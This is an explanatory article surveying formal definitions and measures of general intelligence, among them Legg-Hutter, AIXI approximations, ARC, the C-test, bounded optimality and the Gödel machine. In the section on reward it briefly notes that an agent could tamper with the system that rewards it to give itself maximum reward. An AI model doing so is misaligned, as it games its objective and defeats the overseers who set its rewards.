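| First | A | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Second | B | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Third | B | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.25 |

- On U, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.125 + 0.031 = 0.156.
- On U′, A scores 0.031 and B scores 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375.

A is more intelligent than B on U but less intelligent on U′, even though the agents and environments are the same.

Changing the machine shifts complexities by at most a constant, and consistent with this, no complexity in the table changes by more than three bits. However, three bits change a weight by a factor of eight, and a constant of 20 bits would allow a factor of about a million. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that no theorem can limit the effect of changing the machine on AIXI, although one does for prediction.

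Leike and Hutter showed that the scores depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. For example, an environment can give reward 0 forever if the agent takes AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever if it does anything else. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, which amounts to making the programs for all the others about ten bits longer, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. AIXI built with one of the dogmatic priors described earlier can also come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary machine. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

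Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that rankings can change with the choice of machine. They proposed allowing only simple machines, for example those with few internal states, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of very capable agents. This seems plausible, and a machine designed specifically to punish AIXI's first move is clearly contrived, but they did not prove it.

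Another suggestion is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score well on any machine. In the rigged example, a few practice runs would probably teach AIXI to avoid the fatal first move. Practice would help less with a dogmatic prior, because the agent may never try anything new.

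### Estimating an uncomputable score

No program can compute Υ, since no program can compute K. Legg and Hutter reply that defining intelligence is different from testing for it in practice, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, which no finite set of tests can establish. If they defined randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would therefore keep the strong definition and improve the tests. A fixed test of intelligence could have the same weakness, because a program written for its questions may be useless at anything else.

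Legg and Veness built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Instead of calculating complexities, they generate programs at random and use each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so no further weighting is needed. The estimate is simply the agent's average reward over the sample:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

Rᵢ is the reward the agent earned in a single trial of the i-th program.

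Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added a ninth symbol that writes a random value. On each turn, a program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Because some programs never stop, they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps on a turn. They also ran every program a second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

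They tested six types of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. From lowest score to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order of reward and observation, gave similar results.

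This modestly supports the idea that natural machines give sensible rankings. Legg and Veness made only small changes to BF and tried no other language, though they were somewhat reassured that BF was the first one they tried. The AIQ also differs from Υ in that it leaves out environments that need a lot of computation and replaces the bound on total reward with trials of a fixed length. Almost 40% of the usable programs in the sample were also very simple, with ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, while Legg and Veness already found many with 30 incomprehensible.

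### Should simple environments count for more?

Some objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine and could compute the score. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but reject the weights. They observe that Υ has the form of expected welfare in Bayesian decision theory, where the decision maker assigns a subjective probability to each possible state of the world. Here the probabilities come from Occam's razor, but Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They add that people understand "simplicity" in very different ways, and that the usual arguments for simplicity in machine learning concern computation and generalisation and do not assume that the truth is simple.

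Legg and Hutter defend their measure by arguing that people already treat Occam's razor as a part of intelligence. An IQ test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, and 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4 and 58 for k = 5.

They also describe a game in which a man repeatedly points to a 10-dollar note, asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note only if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes every time. If the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes on the thirteenth round, a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. A good measure should still give the sensible player a higher score, and Υ does so because games with a hidden exception usually need longer programs than games without one.

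The complaint about vagueness is weak, because Kolmogorov complexity gives simplicity an exact meaning once the machine is fixed. Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable if the weights have a finite sum. There are infinitely many computable environments but only finitely many below any given level of complexity, so the total weight of the environments above that level must approach zero as the level rises. None of this justifies halving the weight for every extra bit, and Dominitz and Manski are right that it does not show that the actual world is simple.

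Maximin and minimax regret are decision rules that need no probabilities, but neither can rank agents over all computable environments. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Every agent gets 0 in an environment that never gives a reward, so all agents have the same worst case. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Consider environments that give a reward of 1 only to an agent whose first n actions match a password. With two possible actions and n = 10, there are 1,024 passwords, so for at least one of them the agent's chance of success is at most 1 in 1,024. Longer passwords bring every agent's largest regret arbitrarily close to 1, so this rule can't distinguish between agents either.

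The two rules are useful only with a shorter list of possible worlds. Dominitz and Manski think that intelligence lies mainly in drawing up that list realistically, without ruling out real possibilities or ignoring credible information. They acknowledge that their account leaves open what counts as realistic.

### All worlds or this one

The opposite objection is that the measure includes far too many environments. An engineer wants a system that works in this world, and most computable environments look nothing like it. The measure could even give humans a poor score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as humans.

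A little evidence supports this. Legg and Veness describe experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in the same small artificial environments, each with three, six or nine states connected at random. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They are probably right, but short random programs also produce many environments that don't resemble ordinary life, and the measure gives those environments much of the weight.

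A related argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly stated, all methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply because their average weights environments unevenly. This is correct, but it also means that their measure depends on these weights, without which it might not separate good agents from bad ones at all.

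Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the list to tasks that people care about, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer restriction is to choose a reference machine on which realistic environments have short programs. Legg and Veness had suggested a similar machine, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but thought it would be much harder to develop than BF.

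Designing the reference machine around human surroundings would make the score more useful but less universal. Legg and Hutter present the measure as free of human bias, but such a machine would build that bias in. The freedom to choose a machine makes the measure subjective, yet it is also the only way to adapt the measure to the actual world without dropping any environments. Anyone reporting a score would have to say which machine they used and why.

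### Intelligence as reward

Legg and Hutter use reward because it works for any agent. A tester cannot explain a task in words to a rat or an arbitrary program, but can reward either one, as animal psychologists do with food. The reward can depend on winning at chess or solving a puzzle, so very different tasks can share the aim of collecting reward. They acknowledge that such a test mixes solving the task with working out what the task is. An agent may score badly just because it is slow to notice what earns a reward.

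It is also unclear where reward would come from outside a game, since the physical universe doesn't supply any. Legg and Hutter accept that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in humans this interpretation happens inside the person, as with pain. But an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent, and that they made this system part of the environment for convenience. This simplification works for a test, where an examiner controls the rewards, but less well for an agent that could tamper with the system that rewards it.

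Another objection is that reward depends only on behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. A table can also do well on the Legg-Hutter measure. Leike and Hutter prove, for the version with discounting, that a program can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough turns and acting arbitrarily after that. Such a table exists for any number of turns, though nobody could calculate its entries.

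Legg and Hutter accept this. If a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care how it does so, and they take the same view of understanding and consciousness. They also leave efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but people who think of intelligence as doing a lot with limited resources will want a different definition.

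In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares reward optimisation with five other definitions and prefers one that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this kind cannot be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for scientific work. Carnap's criteria included exactness and similarity to ordinary usage. The Legg-Hutter measure is very exact, but humans might score no better on it than a simple algorithm, so it does not closely match what most people mean by intelligence.

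### From human-level AI to AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), written mostly at Google DeepMind with Legg and Hutter among the authors, uses the measure to place very different systems on one scale. It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. For example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it might need only a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is not an ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain. At the top of the scale is AIXI, which computable systems can approach but never reach.

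Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal". They do not calculate it for any system, and they define AGI and ASI by comparison with people, not by values of Υ. The measure does support their claim that human-level intelligence is not a natural upper limit, since nothing in the formula distinguishes human performance from any other level. It does not show how far apart AGI and ASI are, or how much computing power a system would need to get from one to the other.

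Putting all three on one scale also assumes that a system that beats people at human tasks would have a higher Legg-Hutter score than they do. That may well be true of a system that learns quickly in unfamiliar settings, but it does not follow from the definitions, because human tasks make up only a small part of the total weight and nobody knows where people would fall on the scale. A system could be better than any group of experts at science, law and engineering and still do no better than a simple learner in the small abstract environments that have the most weight.

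AIXI starts with no experience and learns throughout its life, whereas a present-day trained model has already learned from a vast amount of data. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that one should compare AIXI with the whole training method, or give AIXI the same data first. Even then, a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to do better only as the set of tasks becomes broad enough to approach the full measure.

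Finally, they describe the measure as smooth, meaning that with ideal algorithms, more computing power gradually raises the score, although they expect the abilities of actual systems to be uneven. Whether the scale has gaps depends on the reference machine. In Leike and Hutter's example, one environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action determines whether it earns 1 forever or 0 forever. On that machine, every agent with a fixed first action scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

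## Which other formal definitions of general intelligence have been proposed?

An agent's score on the Legg-Hutter measure depends only on the reward it collects. Two agents with equal rewards get equal scores, even if one had a thousand times as much practice or computing power. Most rival definitions are designed to correct an omission of this kind.

### Skill relative to priors and experience

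In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill itself is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-coded knowledge. A program built this way can play superb chess yet be unable to learn any other game.

In his formal model, the system writes a "skill program" that performs the task. On each training step, the program responds to a situation from the task, and the system uses the feedback to write a better program. The final program must then respond to new situations without further help from the system. For a video game, the system might be a learning algorithm and the skill program the trained network that plays.

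For one task and one course of training, the core of Chollet's formula is

θ · GD / (P + E)

- θ is the level of skill that the final program reaches.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the information in the shortest good solution that is still missing from the best program for the training situations.
- P stands for priors, the share of that information the system had at the start.
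- E stands for experience, the share it picked up in training.

The full formula averages this score over possible courses of training and over a chosen set of tasks. Suppose two systems start with P = 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with GD = 0.5. The first needs E = 0.2, so its score is 0.45/0.3 = 1.5. The second needs E = 0.8, so its score is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, which makes the first three times as efficient.

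Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence for all possible minds. He thinks that people can at present meaningfully assess only tasks relevant to humans, so a test should assume only the knowledge that humans are born with. He takes his list of this knowledge from developmental psychology: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. It excludes language and learned symbols such as arrows.

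No program can compute the formula, because its terms are Kolmogorov complexities. The definition is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". For example, a surgeon who handles a familiar emergency well is acting intelligently but may not be learning anything. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one and does not claim that it is the only true one.

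### What the ARC scores measure

Chollet based a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on these ideas. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24% at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports four teams above 85%.

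ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. One reason for the change, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that developers can overfit to a fixed set of puzzles by training on material aimed at it. The scoring is also closer to Chollet's definition. It compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number needed by people new to the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

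The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The newest results Faisal reports are 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard software and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with preserved reasoning.

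The software around a model greatly affects its score. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against the record of play, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games, and it scored 95.35% with this software, after a second attempt at the games it had done badly on. In Chollet's terms, the software is part of the system, and the advice its human authors built into it counts as a prior.

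It is less clear what these scores imply under the definition itself. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes in the game but not its earlier training. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and a language model trained on much of the internet seems to be such a system. But P covers only knowledge that helps with the particular task, and for an unfamiliar game that may be small. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It learned during play by recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The entry did learn from little experience, but its model already contained a lot of knowledge about games and programming.

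Faisal mentions a model of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The winners scored much higher, but this model presumably started with far less prior knowledge. It might therefore rank close to them or even ahead on Chollet's formula, though the scores alone are not enough to tell.

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, object instead that ARC depends on human visual conventions, such as treating a connected patch of colour as an object. They use Sudoku-like grids with explicit rules so that they can control exactly what is new to the solver. Their small model solved 99% of puzzles with new combinations of familiar rules when given a symbolic description of the rules and 95% when given two solved examples. For some new rules, the model did worse with the description than with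 no information, while the examples still helped, a difference that a single score for "novel tasks" would hide.

### Difficulty in bits

The designers of ARC mostly calibrate difficulty against human performance. José Hernández-Orallo has long argued for deriving difficulty from the task itself. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed the C-test, in which a person or machine continues a series of letters. A short program generates each series, and the program's length determines the difficulty.

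A good test item needs one defensible answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is "the nth letter n times", but d if the rule is "a once, then each later letter twice". The two rules are about equally simple, so the C-test rejects the item. It accepts a series only if every program of nearly minimal length that fits the visible letters continues it the same way.

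Program length alone would make difficulty uncomputable. Hernández-Orallo uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time τ:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) : U(p) = x }

Kt can be interpreted as search effort, with each additional bit doubling the search. Levin's universal search tries all programs, giving shorter ones more time, and finds p within about 2^ℓ(p) · τ(p) steps. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of at most 30, which corresponds to about a billion steps of search.

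In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe extended the idea from series to interactive environments, in what they called an anytime test. The test makes the environments harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, so an examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate. It also limits the time for each interaction, which the Legg-Hutter measure does not. The experiments mentioned earlier used a simplified version of this test, and people did no better than Q-learning, which is an awkward result for a test meant to rank humans and machines on one scale.

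Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version, C-test ONE, returns to series but uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is now a hint in English, such as "chemical elements". Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the hint given the series, and its running time is the number of tokens the model processes to reach the answer. A hint with a probability of one in a million is about 20 bits long, and 1,024 tokens add another 10 bits. The model can continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without a hint, so only the running time counts.

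This choice of machine partly addresses the complaint that complexity is arbitrary, because "simple" now roughly means "easy to say for someone who knows human culture". It also lets a weak model set questions for stronger ones, because applying a rule is much easier than finding it. A small model given the hint can confirm an answer that a far better model fails to find without the hint.

Of 151 generated items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Twelve language models then had to give the next five terms of each series. The correlation between difficulty in bits and success was −0.79. The success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one in three at about 190 bits. The hardest item was rated at 380 bits, which leaves room to test better models.

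The correlation is encouraging, but the theory accounts for only part of it, because simpler measures also correlate. Leaving out the running time gives −0.78, and measuring only how improbable the visible terms are under the reference model gives −0.68. The scale also depends on which model serves as the reference machine. GPT-5.6 Sol's threshold is 178 bits with Phi-4 as the reference and 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, well above the hardest item on Qwen3-8B's scale. The bit counts are upper bounds, since the search may have missed hints that would give lower counts. The items come from English-language and mostly Western culture. No people took the test, so it ranks language models but does not yet compare them with humans.

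### Agents with limited resources

In the C-test, running time affects the difficulty of a question. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian put it into the definition of a good agent instead. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they start from the fact that an agent is a program on a particular computer, and that the world keeps moving while it calculates. For a machine M, a class of environments E and a utility function U, the best program is

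l* = arg max V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all programs l that M can run

V is the value of the behaviour that results from running program l on machine M. If a chess program has ten seconds per move, for example, a search that takes an hour to find the perfect move loses on time, so a rough rule that finds a decent move in nine seconds has a higher V. A program meets the definition if no other program would do better on the same machine. It does not have to make the best decision each time or calculate how long it should think.

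Such a program always exists for a finite machine, because there are finitely many programs to compare, but it is hard to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, and the designer would have to know how each one performs in E. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which a program must match the best one in sufficiently hard environments when run on a machine k times as fast, for some fixed k.

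An agent can sometimes meet this weaker standard without knowing the deadline. Suppose a designer has good programs for any deadline known in advance. The agent can run them with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and use the latest finished answer when time runs out. The last finished run always had at least about a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast makes up the loss. The main weakness of bounded optimality as a definition of general intelligence is that the designer chooses E, and if E contains only chess, the best program is a chess program.

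Pei Wang, who has worked on general-purpose reasoning systems since the 1990s, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must be finite, respond in real time, and accept tasks its designer did not foresee. AIXI does not qualify, because it has unlimited computing power. Nor does an ordinary sorting program, which has all the information it needs and never adapts. Wang's definition is a sensible specification for an engineer, and he has built a reasoning system, NARS, to meet it. But it provides no formula for measuring how much more intelligent one system is than another.

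Ben Goertzel's 2010 proposal stays closer to Legg and Hutter. Goertzel replaces their weights with ones that reflect the actual surroundings of some community of agents, and adds explicit goals. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is

Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g), over environments μ and goals g

where ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves it. In the "efficient" version, each V is divided by the computing resources Q that the agent uses.

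This weighting answers the objection that most computable environments look nothing like this world, but someone has to choose the weights, and people with different interests will choose different ones. Efficiency is worth measuring, but dividing by Q can reward programs that achieve very little with very little computation. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 100 units of computation scores 0.009, and one that achieves 0.8 with 10 units scores 0.08, which seems fair. But a trivial program that achieves 0.1 with one unit scores 0.1 and beats both.

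### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, starts with any program and improves it, whereas a bounded-optimal program is the best from the outset. One part of the machine's program deals with the environment while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected reward over its remaining lifetime.

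The proof searcher looks for a proof that running a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change any part of the code, including the searcher. Suppose a rewrite takes 300 seconds to install and saves one second per turn. It saves 700 seconds overall if 1,000 turns remain, but adds 100 seconds if only 200 remain. Before installing it, the machine would need to prove that enough turns remain and that waiting for a better rewrite would not be more useful.

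Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the comparison includes the option of searching further. This optimality is relative to the axioms, so a proven improvement can be harmful if the axioms are wrong about the world.

The larger difficulty is that useful changes rarely come with proofs. A programmer who adjusts a learning algorithm usually expects the change to help and then tests it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some improvements may also be impossible to prove from the machine's axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcell Herreshoff described a related problem in 2013. A natural way for the machine to approve a successor that acts on proofs in the same formal system is to prove that whatever the system proves is true, but a consistent system of this strength cannot prove that about itself.

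Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof in their *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their coding agent rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its success rate on one set of software tasks rose from 20% to 50%. However, the tests cover only a sample of tasks, so they do not guarantee that a change is good in general.

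### Prediction and description length

Two proposals from 2026 return to measuring intelligence. One is the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which Chen prefers to defining intelligence as reward optimisation. Under this hypothesis, intelligence requires both accurate prediction and the ability to benefit from predictions, which Chen calls "gainability". Someone who forecasts rain perfectly but never takes an umbrella lacks this ability. Chen also distinguishes spontaneous predictions from reactive ones.

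The result resembles the division inside AIXI, where Solomonoff's prior supplies predictions and the planner uses them to obtain reward. Like AIXI, it needs something like reward, because an examiner has to decide what counts as a benefit. Chen wants a definition for comparing people with AI systems, but a standard of benefit that is fair to both seems hard to find outside particular tasks.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, does without reward. Kang-Sin Choi's "intelligence density" is

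I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

The density of a system S is log₂ N(S) / C(S), where N(S) is the number of independent outputs S can produce in response to different inputs and C(S) is the length of its complete description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other. A single logic gate has two possible outputs and a description of about 4 bits, so its density is log₂ 2 / 4, or about 0.25.

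Choi focuses on how the density changes as the domain grows. A multiplication table needs more entries for larger numbers, so its density falls towards zero, and Choi says it memorises. A multiplication algorithm has a fixed length and handles numbers of any size, so its density grows without limit, and Choi says it knows multiplication. A hardware circuit that adds n-digit binary numbers is in between, because it needs more gates for longer numbers and its density stays about constant.

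This density separates systems that the Legg-Hutter measure treats alike. Block's table of conversations, which can score well on behaviour alone, has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ in Choi's example with 100-word conversations. Many people will find that a better result. However, a program that copies its input also has a short, fixed description and unlimited independent outputs, so by the same standard it counts as knowing how to copy. Choi accepts that intelligence is always relative to a domain, but the density does not show whether the domain is hard. A few lines of code for multiplication can have a higher density than a person, so density is a poor measure of general ability.

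### Scores, designs and predictors

The table compares the definitions that are precise enough for the comparison, with the Legg-Hutter measure in the first row.

| Definition | Computable? | Counts resources? | Needs a reward? | Humans and machines on one scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter measure | No | No | Yes | Yes, for a fixed reference machine |
| Chollet's efficiency | No, though ARC scores are | Priors and experience, but not computation | A score for each task | Yes, for human tasks |
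| C-test ONE | Upper bounds are | Running time, as part of difficulty | No, only correct answers | Possibly, but no human results |
| Bounded optimality | In principle, for a finite machine and computable values | Yes | A utility function | No, it picks out the best program |
| Wang's adaptation | Not a quantity | Yes | No | No |
| Goertzel's efficient version | Depends on the chosen environments | Yes | Goals | Yes, once someone fixes the weights |
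| Gödel machine | Yes | Yes | A utility function | No, it is a design |
| Choi's density | Only approximately | Description length, but not time | No | Only within a domain |

The Gödel machine is the only one of these that is a design for an agent. It would run on an ordinary computer, although it might never find a useful proof. Bounded optimality and Wang's definition are standards that a buildable agent could meet, but neither specifies how to write the program. The others only score existing agents. ARC and the C-test are the most useful for checking whether a new model is better than the last one because they produce numerical scores, though these are only loosely related to the underlying formulas.

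None of the scores accounts for an environment that predicts the agent, as in Newcomb's problem. Each series in the C-test is fixed before anyone answers it. In Chollet's model, the task receives the skill program's responses but never the program itself. A task could contain a copy of one program and so predict its responses, but it would make the same prediction for every other program. The Legg-Hutter measure has the same limitation because its environments receive only the agent's actions.

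Russell and Subramanian's environments also respond only to actions, but their definition would be easy to extend to environments that respond to the program itself, because it already compares whole programs. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor reads the program before filling the boxes, the bounded-optimal program takes one box, because the program affects what the boxes contain. Even a programmer who reasons by CDT would write a one-boxing program for the same reason.

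A Gödel machine could reach the same result by itself if its axioms included the fact that a predictor was going to read its code. It could prove that becoming a one-boxer would increase its expected utility, and rewrite itself before the predictor read the code. If the predictor has already read the code, the outcome depends on whether a rewrite counts as evidence about the prediction under the machine's axioms, and EDT and CDT differ on that point.

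## Can AIXI be approximated, and do present AI systems approximate it?

No program can run AIXI exactly, so every practical version has to simplify it. On each turn, Hutter's own version, AIXItl, runs every program shorter than l bits for at most t steps and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on its future reward (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*).

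AIXItl takes about 2^l · t steps per turn. With l = 100, there are about 10³⁰ programs, and a computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need roughly 40,000 years to choose one action. A 100-bit program is only as long as about twelve characters of ordinary text. AIXItl also rejects a good program if it has no proof that the program is good, much as the Gödel machine rejects unproven improvements to its code.

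Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior changes the weights instead. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so a program that runs for a billion years counts for as much as an equally short one that finishes at once. Under the speed prior, a program that takes twice as long to produce the same output gets roughly half the weight. Slow programs then get so little weight that a computer can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy.

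*The New AI* describes an agent that plans as AIXI does but predicts with the speed prior. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior dominates the true environment, as Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable environment. The speed prior may not dominate an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate. Genewein and colleagues consider such versions of AIXI still impractical.

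### An approximation that plays small games

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. It replaces both AIXI's planner and its universal prior with methods that need less computation. The agent later scored highest on Legg and Veness's AIQ test.

For planning, MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. One test game takes place on a 4×4 grid, with four actions and two possible percepts. An exact search twelve turns ahead would have to consider 8¹², or about 69 billion, sequences of actions and percepts, while MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred. Each sampled future begins with actions that did well in earlier samples or that the search has rarely tried, and continues with random actions up to the horizon. With enough samples, the estimated value of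 each action converges to the exact value.

For learning, the agent uses context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm from data compression. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits, and different branches can look back different distances. At each node of the tree, CTW calculates

P = ½ · P(stop) + ½ · P₀ · P₁

P(stop) is the probability of the data assuming that looking further back does not help. P₀ and P₁ are the values of P at the two branches below, for histories in which the next bit back was 0 and 1 respectively. Each further split introduces a factor of one half, so smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff's prior. There are 458,330 possible trees of depth at most five, but CTW averages over all of them exactly by updating only six nodes per bit.

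In a game called Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to hide the gold has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, its confidence rises to 97% and the expected reward to about 6.7. A good player therefore has to listen at least twice before opening a door. MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play nearly perfectly without being given the rules. The table shows what it needed to reach near-optimal play in five of the games.

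| Game | Turns of experience | Sampled futures per move | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses (random opponent) | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

Veness and colleagues compared the agent with two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and it did at least as well as both on every game used in the comparison. They also tested it on a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent sees only nearby walls and whatever is in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

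These are impressive results for one program with no knowledge of any game, but five million turns is a lot of practice for poker with three cards. CTW can only find patterns in a limited number of recent bits, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also loses AIXI's ability to decide when to explore, because its planning horizon is too short to include most of the benefit of new information, so they had to make it act at random much of the time early in training.

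### Self-AIXI

AIXI works out its whole future plan again on every turn. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that mostly predicts what it will do. Self-AIXI has the usual mixture of environments, ξ, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that it might be following. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule on its own past actions. Its choice after a history h is

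a = arg max Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the expected reward, under ξ, of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. The agent optimises only the present action. However, ζ then learns from the improved action, so the next choice starts from a better prediction.

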